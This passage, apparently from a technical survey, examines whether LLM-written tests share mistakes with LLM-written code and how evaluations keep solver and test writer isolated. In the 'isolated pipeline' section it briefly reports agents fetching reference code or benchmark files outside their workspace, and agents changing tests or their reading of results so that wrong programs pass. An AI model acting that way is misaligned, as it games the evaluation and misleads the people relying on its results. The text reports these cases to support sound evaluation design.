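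Z also rises if some tests are harder than others, because the formula treats a failure as equally likely on every test. Suppose 100 tests have the two levels of difficulty from the earlier example, so that ten have θ = 0.55 and ninety have θ = 0.05. Two programs that fail independently on each test will each fail about ten tests and share 3.25 failures on average. This gives a Z of about 2.5, even though only the difficulty of the tests connects their failures. Separating edge cases from ordinary tests removes some of this effect, but difficulty still varies within each group. A high Z therefore shows that programs tend to fail on the same tests, which is enough to make a vote among them less reliable, but it doesn't show that they made the same mistake.

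Nogueira and colleagues also measured the gain from voting as a fraction of the gain that independent programs would give. For example, if single programs solve 88% of problems on average and a vote of independent programs would solve 95%, a vote that solves 91% achieves about 0.43 of the possible gain. In the experiment, votes of three programs achieved 0.43 of the possible gain and votes of five achieved 0.44. When all the programs came from one model, the fractions were 0.27 and 0.24. Changing the language or the prompt made much less difference than changing the model.

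Mixing models also has limits. The strongest pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 the better of the two achieved alone. The study did not include the largest frontier models. It used contest problems, which are small and precisely specified, and the researchers argue that such problems are a best case for independence because real projects add ambiguity.

### From a second program to an expected output

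Knight and Leveson mention a popular argument that writing a program twice would let engineers test it on huge numbers of inputs without working out the correct outputs. If the two programs agreed, the engineers would assume both were right. A generated test relies on much the same assumption, with the expected output in place of the second program's output.

| Program's output | Expected output | Result |
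|---|---|---|
| right | right | pass |
| wrong | right | fail, and the error is exposed |
| right | wrong | fail, a false rejection |
| wrong | wrong in a different way | fail, though for the wrong reason |
| wrong | the same wrong output | pass, and the error stays hidden |

When two outputs are both wrong, the error stays hidden only if they match. *BACE* (2026), which describes a system that improves programs and tests together, calls such a match a "coincidental pass". It assigns a separate probability to an "accidental pass", in which a wrong program passes a valid test.

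A joint failure rate, such as the 3.25% above, is therefore an upper limit on how often two writers give the same wrong answer. The gap between the two rates depends on what the function returns. If it returns true or false, only one answer is wrong, so two wrong answers always match. Numbers and text allow many wrong answers, but writers who misread the task in the same way, as with `circular_shift`, will still give the same wrong answer.

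The number of tests needed to expose a fault also depends on how much of the fault the test writer repeats. Suppose the inputs are random and, for a share *r* of the inputs that trigger the fault, the test's expected output is the same wrong answer that the program gives. Exposing the fault then takes on average 1/(1 − *r*) times as many tests as it would if the test writer repeated none of it, which is twice as many if *r* is 0.5 and ten times as many if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1, no number of tests will expose the fault.

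*Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang et al., 2025) describes a contest problem that required selecting at least as many black balls as white ones. A generated program always selected equal numbers. A separately generated check of its output contained the same flawed calculation, so the check accepted the program.

Their remedy is to give the second writer a different problem with a known relationship to the original. For example, it might have to work out which inputs could have produced a given output, which usually requires a different algorithm. Eckhardt and Lee's formula helps to explain why this could work. If the two writers have different levels of difficulty, θ₁ and θ₂, on each input, then

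$$P(\text{both fail}) = (\text{mean } \theta_1)(\text{mean } \theta_2) + \text{covariance of } \theta_1 \text{ and } \theta_2$$

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both writers. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and joint failures are then rarer than under independence. In tests with three models, the method raised the probability of selecting a correct program by 16% over alternatives such as generated tests.

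*CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to find the suspicious matches between programs and tests instead. Like CodeT, it runs every program on every test, but it picks out the test that the fewest programs pass, ignoring those that none pass. It treats this test as the most likely to share a mistake with the programs that passed it, and prompts the model to replace it. This makes sense when the mistake is unusual. But if most programs implement `circular_shift` as a rotation, the test that the fewest pass could be the one with the correct expected output, "321".

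The experiments with pairs of programs show that keeping writers apart doesn't make their failures independent. They don't measure how often a solver and a test writer make the same mistake, because the two do different jobs. A test writer often works out an expected output without running any code, so it can make arithmetic mistakes that a program would not, but it can't make some typical programming errors, such as using the wrong array index. In the contest problems, some programs failed together because they ran out of time. A program that times out returns no output, so it can't match a wrong expected output. These differences probably make identical errors by solvers and test writers less common than the experiments suggest.

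Other differences from LLM code evaluation make the experiments' results look too favourable. The experiments used random inputs, which included the hard cases whether or not anyone had thought of them. An LLM test writer chooses its own inputs and may overlook the same cases as the solver. The researchers also screened out poor programs before measuring anything, while generated tests are often used unchecked.

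To measure common failures directly, researchers would give isolated solvers and test writers the same inputs and count how often both produced the same wrong output. The closest result so far is from Chen, Hong and colleagues, who found that on most HumanEval problems, wrong programs rarely passed wrong tests. In that experiment, the same model wrote both the programs and the tests.

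## Whether a different model makes a more independent tester

Two sessions of one model can misread a task in the same way, so an evaluator might have a different model write the tests. The evaluator can use separate sessions of one model, two models from one family, or models from different developers. These arrangements remove different causes of shared errors, but none removes them all.

### What each arrangement removes

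Separate sessions stop the test writer from copying mistakes out of the solver's code, the problem Konstantinou and colleagues measured. They also help with random slips, because a model samples its output and may get something right in one session that it gets wrong in another. They don't help with errors the model has learned, such as a tendency to read `circular_shift` as an ordinary rotation.

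Two models from the same family, such as a large and a small version, have different weights, so the larger one may account for a rule that the smaller one misses. But their developer usually trains them on much of the same data with similar methods, and sometimes trains the smaller one on the larger one's outputs.

Models from different developers usually share neither weights nor private training data, but they have learned from much of the same public code, in which a function that shifts digits nearly always rotates them. A developer's name also doesn't always identify a model's origins. DeepSeek, for example, made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by further training a model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

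| Cause of shared errors | One model, separate sessions | Two models of one family | Models from different developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solver's code in the test writer's prompt | gone | gone, if the sessions are separate | gone, if the sessions are separate |
| The same weights | remains | mostly gone | usually gone |
| The developer's own data and methods | remains | mostly remains | mostly gone |
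| Public code and text | remains | remains | remains |
| A hard or ambiguous specification | remains | remains | remains |

### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used models' answers from two public leaderboards, HELM and Hugging Face, and ran a regression to estimate what raised that rate.

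| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42.3% |
| Same wrong answer, by chance | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Effect of the same developer | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Effect of the same architecture | no data | +7.6 points |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

The last row is the sum of three regression terms. On HELM, accuracy mattered much more than the developer, so two accurate models from different companies would agree on wrong answers more often than two average models from one company. On Hugging Face, a shared developer and architecture mattered more. Even there, the regression predicts about 40% agreement for average models with neither in common, roughly three times the chance rate, so changing developers reduces the overlap but leaves most of it.

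Some overlaps had no apparent cause. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

They also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others, much as a test writer supplies expected outputs. This overstated the accuracy of less accurate models, especially those from the same developer, because shared mistakes counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of models more accurate than the one that supplied the key.

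These percentages don't carry over directly to code. A HELM question has only three wrong options, so even unrelated models often pick the same one, while a program can return countless wrong outputs. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro and found seven questions on which at least 36 of them gave the same wrong answer. On six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such questions exceptional, but also found that GPT-4o often strongly preferred one option when given the options without the question, a bias with no obvious counterpart in writing expected outputs.

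A newer paper, Nogueira and colleagues' *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measures the overlap on programming tasks using Z, a score for failures shared beyond chance. On ordinary tests, Z averaged about 2 and was only 0.36 lower for programs from different models than for programs from the same model. On edge cases, it was 0.78 lower. Some of the different models were related, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder, so the difference for unrelated models could be larger.

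Their results for strong models disagree with those of Kim and colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest score of any pair, at 0.80, while two weaker models from different developers, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2, scored 2.40. One likely reason is that the weaker models shared simple faults, such as slow loops, that the strongest ones avoided. The studies also measured different things, since two programs can fail the same test with different outputs. Neither study shows how similar the coding mistakes of today's strongest models are.

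*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) comes closer to measuring what matters for tests. It studies models that translate programming tasks into formal specifications, which can determine whether an output is correct and so can serve as oracles. When two separately generated specifications in the same formal language were both wrong, they were wrong in exactly the same way 25.2% of the time on HumanEval+ and 10.1% of the time on LiveCodeBench. When the two specifications used different formal languages, the rates fell to 21.9% and 5.7%. These rates probably understate the risk for a single test, because two specifications that differ somewhere can still agree on the wrong output for one input. The drop also suggests that changing the form of the work, such as the formal language, can slightly reduce shared mistakes without changing the model.

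Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared self-checking, checking within a family and checking across families directly. Their models solved problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, then judged whether proposed answers were correct. The researchers measured how much the judging helped with a quantity they call verifier gain:

$$\text{gain} = (\text{share of accepted answers that are correct}) - (\text{share of all answers that are correct})$$

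Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from another model family. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. A model also accepted more of a solver's wrong answers when the two models' written solutions were more alike.

A shared bias would explain this pattern, but so might repeated checking. Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, and DeepSeek models in 73%, so a second check by the same model may have added little. The study also had no programming tasks, and its judges saw the answers they were judging, which makes them more like test writers who can read the solution than ones who can't.

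### Shared blind spots or weak tests

Ma and colleagues argue that generated tests have the same blind spots as generated code. They had models write 50 tests per contest problem. On AtCoder problems with official tests, the models' programs did substantially better on the models' tests than on the official ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the tests don't challenge the models' biases.

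Weak tests alone would produce the same gap, because any program does better on easy tests. The generated suites were weak, often detecting fewer than 60% of the wrong programs that human contestants had submitted. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case from engineering simulation. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a test whose error tolerance was larger than the displacement it was supposed to check, so a program that always returned zero would have passed, whoever wrote it. The model's program passed the model's own tests but failed all six of the evaluators' checks.

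Ma and colleagues also found that test suites built from model-written inputs missed far more bugs in human code than in model-written code. The models' errors clustered together, while human errors were more varied. The researchers call the result a "homogenization trap", in which tests target the kinds of mistakes that models make and neglect the rest.

This is a problem for anyone who uses such tests on human code, but it is different from a test writer and a solver sharing mistakes. If they tended to miss the same things, the tests should be unusually bad at detecting the *models'* bugs, and Ma and colleagues found the reverse. The human bugs may have been harder to detect.

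Nearly all testers share some blind spots. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* found that tests from four models focused on normal inputs and expected behaviour and neglected unusual values and errors, as human testers also tend to do. Replacing one of these models with another would not fix this problem.

Researchers could separate shared blind spots from weak tests by having two models each write tests, then running both sets on wrong programs from both models. The invented results below show how often each set might accept each model's wrong programs.

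| | Wrong programs by model A | Wrong programs by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by model A | 40% | 25% |
| Tests by model B | 45% | 50% |

Averaged over models A and B, a model's tests accept 45% of its own wrong programs and 35% of the other model's. Each model appears once as test writer and once as solver in both averages, so the ten-point difference can't come from one model writing weaker tests or making subtler mistakes. The difference doesn't show up in A's programs alone, where A's own tests seem to be the better choice because they accept 40% of the wrong programs and B's accept 45%.

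The researchers would then need to find out whether the difference comes from the inputs or the expected outputs. They could recompute the expected outputs with a reference solution, as *Coding Triangle* did, and see how much of the difference remains. They would also need many models, since a single pair could differ for some unrelated reason.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* provides related evidence from four models that wrote test suites from change requests for real codebases without seeing any solution. The researchers ran each suite on the correct human program and on wrong programs that the same model had written for the same request.

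| Model | Suites that accepted the correct human program | Suites that accepted the model's own wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 49.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 31.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 16.5% |

Claude Fable 5's test suites accepted the model's own wrong programs more often than the correct human-written program. Weak tests alone wouldn't explain this, because they would accept the correct program too. The result suggests that the model's tests and programs shared assumptions that the human programmer didn't make. Some of these assumptions may be harmless, such as a name or an error message that the request left open. The evidence is also thin, because Claude Fable 5 had written wrong programs for only seven codebases, and the 95% interval around its 87% runs from 71% to 99%. GLM-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. The figures also don't show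 how often the suites would accept another model's wrong programs, which is the comparison needed to isolate the effect.

### Otterson's two experiments

*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) tested whether a model from another developer is better at filling the gaps in a test suite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a first suite for an existing Python module. A tool then made mutants of the module and recorded which ones the suite missed. A second model, the critic, saw these mutants and wrote tests to catch them, for up to four rounds.

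The critic was either Claude Sonnet 5 again or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which cost about the same per token. Tests that failed on the original module didn't count. Every result came from running the code, so no model judged another model's work.

#### The false effect

The first experiment covered five modules. In the initial analysis, GPT caught 217 mutants that Claude missed, and Claude caught none that GPT missed. If each of these mutants had been equally likely to favour either critic, the probability of such a one-sided result would be

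$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{217} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{-66}$$

The cause was that Otterson's software cut off Claude's replies at 16,000 tokens. It set no limit for GPT, which wrote much shorter replies. When the limit cut off a test file, the software rejected the file and gave Claude no credit for that round. On the `packaging` module, both of Claude's rounds as critic ended at exactly 16,000 tokens.

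Nothing crashed, and the failure reasons recorded in the logs seemed unrelated to length. The automatic checks missed the problem, which was found only when a sceptical review of the finished analysis looked into why those rounds had failed. The tiny probability was also misleading because it treats the mutants as 217 separate coin tosses, when a single truncated reply could make Claude lose dozens of them at once.

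#### The null result

Otterson raised the limit and reran the affected parts. Claude then caught 68 of 69 mutants on `packaging`, the same number as GPT. This removed 32 of the 217. The other 185 came from a module that Otterson dropped after four more attempts to run Claude as critic on it failed for technical reasons. The experiment therefore never showed that the critics were equally good on that module.

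After these changes, the critics differed on only five mutants. All five came from one module and favoured GPT, which gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. Otterson had set a threshold of 0.05 in advance, so the result did not count as support for a difference, but no split of five mutants could have met that threshold. On the other three modules, both critics caught all or nearly all the mutants, which left almost no room for a difference. The null result is therefore only weak evidence that the choice of critic doesn't matter.

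#### The shared starting suite

A review of the manuscript by other models found another flaw in the first experiment. Claude had written a new starting suite for each critic, and these suites varied widely. On one module, Claude's repeated attempts caught anywhere from 50 to 168 mutants before any critic began work.

For the second experiment, Otterson collected five starting suites for each of four modules and gave the same suites to both critics. Claude caught an average of 78% of the mutants that the starting suites had missed. GPT's average was 17.8 percentage points higher, with an interval from 3.9 to 34.7 points. The results varied widely between modules.

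| Module | GPT's average lead | Where the lead came from |
|---|---|---|
| `graph-guard` | 44.0 points | Claude stopped at 5 of 10 mutants in every run |
| `packaging` | 19.5 points | a single run in which Claude caught nothing |
| `rag-guard` | 6.7 points | one mutant in each of two runs |
| `idna` | 1.1 points | three mutants in total |

In that `packaging` run, the software rejected Claude's first reply for a formatting error and cut off the second at the new limit of 32,000 tokens. Starting from the same suite, GPT caught 39 of the 40 remaining mutants. Without this run, the average lead falls to 12.9 points, and the lower end of the interval is 0.4 points under a stricter calculation.

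The results on `graph-guard` are better evidence of a difference in ability. In three of the five runs, the software accepted all of Claude's replies, but Claude caught only half of the remaining mutants.

#### Why this does not isolate model family

Otterson calls the second experiment a comparison of two configurations, each made up of a model, its developer's API, and the way both interact with the testing software. Claude's longer replies, formatting errors and length limit all affect the result, but they are unrelated to whether Claude overlooks the same cases as the model that wrote the first suite.

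GPT might also be the better critic no matter which model writes the first suite. Checking this would require GPT to write the starting suites and both models to continue them. If GPT still did better, its advantage could not come from being different from the first test writer, but if Claude did better, a fresh perspective would be a more likely explanation. A convincing experiment would also need several models from each developer.

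The experiment doesn't directly test for shared misreadings either, because no model acted as solver and the original module decided which tests were valid. A critic from another developer could help a great deal in this setting and still write a test based on a shared misreading, such as one that requires `circular_shift` to return "123".

### Weighing strength against difference

If models from two developers write tests equally well, an evaluator can choose the one unrelated to the solver. The choice is harder when the unrelated model is weaker.

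A model's family alone is a poor guide to how well its tests expose wrong code. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) measured the share of wrong human submissions that 20 test inputs from each model could expose. It was 95.7% for Qwen3-32B, 73.1% for the older Qwen2.5-72B and 80.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. These models are dated and the task didn't require expected outputs, but the two Qwen models differed more from each other than either did from GPT-4.1.

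Test writers also differ in how often they reject correct code. On quantum programming tasks, *QTestBench* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro's tests a score of 0.96 for accepting correct programs, compared with 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.42 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.37 for Qwen3-Coder. Switching from Gemini 3 Pro to Qwen3-Coder would make the tests much worse at accepting correct programs, apart from any effect of independence.

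The pass-rate formula can be used to compare two test writers. Suppose 60% of a solver's programs are correct. A strong test writer from the same model family as the solver passes 95% of the correct programs (s = 0.95) and, because of shared mistakes, 30% of the wrong ones (m = 0.30). A weaker test writer from another developer has s = 0.80 and m = 0.25.

| | Strong, related | Weaker, unrelated |
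|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that pass | 0.6 × 0.95 = 57% | 0.6 × 0.80 = 48% |
| Wrong programs that pass | 0.4 × 0.30 = 12% | 0.4 × 0.25 = 10% |
| Observed pass rate | 69% | 58% |
| Share of passing programs that are correct | 83% | 83% |

If the goal is to accept only correct programs, the two are about equally good, because that share depends on the ratio of s to m. The related test writer is then the better choice, since it rejects far fewer correct programs. The unrelated one makes a pass more trustworthy only if

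$$\frac{m_{\text{unrelated}}}{m_{\text{related}}} < \frac{s_{\text{unrelated}}}{s_{\text{related}}}$$

In this example, its m would have to be below about 0.253. The condition for replacing Gemini 3 Pro with Qwen3-Coder is much stricter if we treat the QTestBench scores as values of s. Qwen3-Coder's tests would have to accept fewer than 39 wrong programs for every 100 that Gemini's tests accept.

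The answer can change if the goal is to rank solvers. Suppose the evaluator adds a second solver that is correct 65% of the time and isn't related to either test writer. The strong test writer has no special tendency to share this solver's mistakes, so it accepts only 15% of its wrong programs. The second solver then scores 61.75% + 5.25% = 67%, below the first solver's 69%, although its true accuracy is five points higher. The weaker test writer accepts correct and wrong programs at the same rates for both solvers. It gives the second solver 52% + 8.75%, or about 61%, and the first 58%, so it ranks them correctly even though both scores are too low.

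This works only if the test writer is unrelated to both solvers. In a benchmark that compares models from every major developer, any model that writes the tests will be related to some of the solvers.

An evaluator can also require programs to pass both suites, which would reject 24% of the solver's correct programs. If the two suites miss wrong programs independently, a wrong program has a 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% chance of passing both, and about 94% of the programs that pass are correct. But if every wrong program that passes the unrelated suite also passes the related one, the chance stays at 25%. Only 82% of the passing programs are then correct, slightly fewer than with either suite alone, because using both suites rejects more correct programs. Experiments with mixed-model voting suggest that real models fall between these extremes.

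## How evaluations separate the two writers

A test writer from another developer can still copy the solver's mistakes if it can open the solver's files, so evaluators need to control what each writer can access. The experiment with forbidden tests showed that instructions alone are not enough. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) concludes that isolation must be "structural rather than instructional".

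### An isolated pipeline

The steps below combine practices from several evaluations.

1. Freeze the specification. Before either writer starts, the evaluators fix the task description and the interface (the names, arguments and return types that the program must provide). They also record a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. *Veritas* (2026), which generates programs that check agents' work, hashes every input in this way. If the evaluators instead reworded an unclear sentence after seeing the solver's program, the new wording could pass the solver's reading on to the test writer.

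2. Start two separate sessions. This prevents leaks through shared memory, which includes the conversation and any notes that an agent keeps between sessions. Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, lets one model fill both roles, but not in one continuous session. *Who Verifies the Builder?* adds that the solver's own control loop must not start, configure or stop the test writer.

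3. Give each writer only its permitted inputs. Each one works in its own container, a closed environment that holds only the folders the evaluators mount (make available) in it. They leave out the repository's history, since old or later commits may contain the solution, and block all network access except the connection to the model. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, some agents in early runs searched for the reference code outside their workspace. The researchers then isolated the workspace but left the internet on, and agents downloaded files from the benchmark's public repository, which held tasks from an earlier version.

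4. Store the outputs separately. Neither writer can read the folder where the other saves its work. A shared temporary folder or build cache would defeat this, because it might hold a compiled copy of the program.

5. Freeze both outputs. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), where agents rebuild existing software, the evaluators end all of an agent's processes at handoff and lock its files, so nothing left running can change them. *VerifierBench* (2026) likewise fixes each generated checking program before running it on hidden cases. Freezing also prevents more ordinary mistakes. Among 249 wrong submissions in the *Scientific Coding* study, 15 came from agents that changed the program after their last test. In another 30 cases, the agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit a wrong program.

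6. Run the program and tests in a third environment. The evaluators copy both into a fresh container and delete it afterwards, so that nothing carries over to the next run. KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, shows why. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), it left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where submitted programs could read them. Error messages stay with the evaluators too, unless they have decided in advance what a writer may learn. *Who Verifies the Builder?* proposes returning only a counterexample, which consists of the input, the program's behaviour and the requirement it violated.

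When one of these barriers fails, the result is no longer a valid measurement. RecreationWorld's evaluators therefore discard a run that fails an isolation check instead of giving it a lower score. Evaluators also need to close shortcuts that no agent has used. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found shortcuts in 24 tasks in the AutoLab benchmark, although several agents had solved those tasks without using them. In 19 of the 24 tasks, the shortcut came from leftover hidden state or flaws in the evaluation pipeline.

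### OpenSkill's isolated verifier

*OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent writes its own "skills" (instructions and scripts for a type of task). One session, the creator, writes the skills and uses them to produce output files. A second session, the verifier, writes tests for those files. The creator then revises the skills until the tests pass or it runs out of rounds. The benchmark's own tests stay hidden until the end, so they show how accurate the verifier's tests were.

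The verifier receives the task instruction, the environment files, the creator's output files, and facts from a web search for checking answers, such as the number of rows in a public dataset. It starts in a fresh session, without the creator's conversation, reasoning or code. The system never mounts or copies the benchmark's `tests/` and `solution/` directories into the container, although they sit beside the `environment/` directory on the host computer. The system also removes the benchmark's name from every web search.

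The barrier between the two writers is weaker because the verifier works in the creator's container, and only the separate session and its prompt keep it away from the creator's code. The verifier also sees the outputs it has to judge, so it could copy a wrong value into a test, although it is instructed to calculate expected values independently. Yan and colleagues also mention in their audit that a single pass-or-fail bit from the hidden tests can reach the process when the verifier returns to write deeper tests.

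Yan and colleagues compared the verifier's verdicts with the hidden tests' results on 84 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark of practical agent tasks. The counts below were calculated from their percentages.

| | Hidden tests passed | Hidden tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's tests passed | 33 | 25 |
| Verifier's tests failed | 8 | 18 |

The verifier's tests accepted 33 of 41 correct results, so recall, which is s in the pass-rate formula, was 80.5%. They also accepted 25 of 43 wrong results, so m was 58%. Of the 58 results that passed, 33 were correct, a precision of 56.9%. Since 48.8% of all results were correct, a pass raised the chance that a result was correct by only about eight percentage points.

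Most of these errors had causes other than leaks. Twelve of the 25 false acceptances were near misses that passed 81% of the hidden tests on average. Eleven were partly correct, such as a well-formed data file with wrong numbers. The last two were completely wrong, and the verifier lacked the specialist knowledge to detect the errors. Five of the eight false rejections occurred because the verifier's tests failed to run.

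On 15 sampled tasks, an LLM judge found that the verifier's tests addressed 120 of the 135 purposes of the hidden tests. But a test can address the right requirement and still be too lenient or check for the wrong value. Yan and colleagues conclude that the verifier's tests track true outcomes "closely enough to gate skill generation on their own", which seems too strong given that more than half of the wrong results passed.

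On SocialMaze, a separate benchmark of social reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower with more rounds of feedback from the same verifier. It scored 82.7% with up to three rounds of revision, 79.9% with up to five and 78.0% with up to ten. Yan and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting to the verifier's tests, a form of the feedback leak described earlier. The model scored 81.6% without any skills, which was higher than its scores with five or ten rounds. The result covers one model on one benchmark, and some of the fall may be noise.

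### Three other designs

Other evaluations separate the writers at different points. In the *Scientific Coding* study, a coder and a tester worked on engineering simulations. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) hid existing programs from test writers. *RepoZero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) hid a test suite from agents that had to rewrite a software library in another language.

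| Evaluation | What the test writer gets | What the solver gets | Source of expected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | task, environment files, output files, web facts | failed assertions, sometimes a diagnosis | test writer |
| *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* | task, callable program, compiled file | written feedback, names of failed tests | test writer |
| Qi and colleagues | requirement, interface, project with code removed | no solver, since the program already exists | test writer |
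| Zhang and colleagues | existing library and sample code that calls it | interface description, four example tests | existing library |

#### A tester with a compiled program

The *Scientific Coding* study gave its tester the specification, a function it could call, and a `.pyc` file, but no source code. The coder could run its own program at most three times before handing over each new version. The tester kept its tests from one version to the next and decided when to submit. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each took both roles on 17 tasks, with five trials per task.

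A tester can still learn much about a program from its `.pyc` file. The file contains bytecode, the instructions that Python produces from source code. Bytecode omits comments and formatting but keeps constants and the names of functions and variables. Python's standard `dis` module prints the instructions in readable form, and a decompiler can often reconstruct something close to the source. For the faulty `circular_shift`, the listing would show that the program divides the shift by the number of digits and keeps the remainder, with no branch for large shifts. A tester could copy that behaviour into its tests or notice the missing rule, but either way it would have read the program. The paper doesn't discuss whether testers could read the bytecode.

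Evaluators could close this weakness by running the program in a separate container and passing only inputs and outputs between the two containers. *RecreationWorld* notes a similar weakness on Android, where an agent could in principle recover the installed reference app's code. Even with separate containers, a tester can still call the program and copy its answers.

The table compares the pairs' results with those of each model working alone. The last two columns estimate the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds (Pass@3) and the chance that all three succeed (Pass³).

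| Coder | Correct | Pass@3 | Pass³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra alone | 82.4% | 93.5% | 68.8% |
| Astra, with Fable as tester | 92.9% | 97.6% | 88.8% |
| Fable alone | 87.1% | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| Fable, with Astra as tester | 88.2% | 91.8% | 84.7% |

Astra improved greatly, but Fable produced only one more correct submission out of 85. Even Astra's gain can't be attributed to isolating the tester from the source code, because the models working alone wrote a single response and could not run any code. A fair comparison would keep the pair and its budget the same and vary only whether the tester could read the source.

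In one trial, Astra, working as an isolated tester, found errors in Fable's program for a task on stretchy materials. The first version matched a known solution almost exactly, but when Astra tried other loads and shapes, it failed seven of Astra's 15 tests. After one correction, another test moved the whole boundary by the same amount. Every interior point should have moved equally, but one ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative and fixed it. Astra did not need the source code to think of that test because the expected result follows from physics.

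Even so, the testers approved all 170 submissions, including 16 that were wrong. Fifteen of those came from two tasks. One task was to write the mathematical functions that describe a particular triangular element, and the other was to write a plate calculation that uses the same element, without any helper code. Both pairs struggled with these tasks, although the coder and tester in each pair came from different developers. This pattern fits Eckhardt and Lee's account of inputs that are hard for everyone, but it doesn't show whether the testers expected the same wrong values or failed to test the faulty parts.

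#### Tests for a hidden implementation

Qi and colleagues took requirements from eight open-source projects. Each requirement describes a starting situation, an action and an expected result. In one version of the task, the researchers replaced the code that implements the requirement with placeholders. In the other, they removed all the production code except the declarations, which give method names and arguments. The test writers worked in a sandbox that could reach only the model provider, and the researchers later ran the tests on the complete project.

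OpenAI's Codex agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the configuration with the most passing tests. When only the relevant code was hidden, 82.8% of its tests passed on the real program, but only 33.8% both passed and caught every mutant that the developers' own test caught. The second standard is strict, since this configuration's passing tests caught 91% of those mutants on average.

Hiding the rest of the code lowered the share of passing tests by 2.5 to 9.1 points for the five configurations with high reasoning effort. The share that also met the strict standard fell by only 0.1 to 3.7 points. Seeing the surrounding code therefore mainly helped the models write tests that ran. The benchmark doesn't measure the full effect of isolation, because no test writer saw the complete program.

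#### RepoZero's hidden suite

RepoZero separates the two writers by restricting what the solver can see. An agent must rewrite a Python library in JavaScript, or a C or C++ library in Rust, from a description of the library's functions and four example tests. The other tests never enter the agent's file system. A model chose the inputs for these tests, and the original library served as the reference solution. Zhang and colleagues ran each test 20 times and discarded any that produced errors or varying outputs.

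RepoZero also tests a feedback loop, in which a testing agent writes new tests, runs the original library to get the correct answers, and sends any errors to the coding agent. With DeepSeek V3.1 in the OpenHands agent system, the share of tasks that passed the hidden tests rose from 26.1% without feedback to 36.2% after one round and 42.9% after two. OpenSkill's score on SocialMaze, however, fell with more than three rounds. The tasks, models and numbers of rounds all differ, but a plausible reason for the contrast is that RepoZero's feedback uses correct answers. Most new software has no original program to supply them.

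### What isolation costs

Isolating the test writer can help even when its tests aren't perfect. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, a verifier in a fresh session caught more of 46 inserted faults than the tests written by the program's author, and its tests rarely contained wrong expectations. A verifier from another provider caught no more. But an isolated test writer lacks information it could legitimately use.

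#### Guessing the interface

A test writer that sees only a description of `circular_shift` may expect the number 321, while the program returns the text "321". The program then fails the test even though its logic is right. Evaluators can prevent this by giving both writers a contract that specifies the interface. The *Scientific Coding* tasks also specify the order of values in each array and the errors that a function should raise.

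A contract helps test writers only with what it covers. Qi and colleagues supplied declarations for the main methods, but not for every helper needed to set up a test. Codex invented parts of an interface or connected them wrongly in 45% of its failed attempts with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 41% with GPT-6 Luna. Forty of Luna's tests for one project called a method that did not exist. In another 25% of failures with DeepSeek and 43% with Luna, the test called a real method in a way that the method's code rejects, which a declaration doesn't show.

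The contract can also leak information to the test writer. Qi and colleagues chose their declarations by tracing which methods the developers' own tests called, so the test writer can infer from the list which parts of the program matter. They limited the leak by leaving out the setup steps, the values passed to each method, the order of the calls and the checks. The risk is greater when evaluators extract the contract from the solver's finished program. For example, an argument called `reverse_if_too_large` would reveal a rule that the test writer should have found in the specification.

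Writing the contract before either program exists avoids that leak, but a mistake in the contract can mislead both writers. For example, `circular_shift` should return "010" when it shifts 100 by 1. If the contract wrongly says that the function returns a whole number, both writers will drop the leading zero, and the incorrect solution will pass the test.

#### Rejecting valid alternatives

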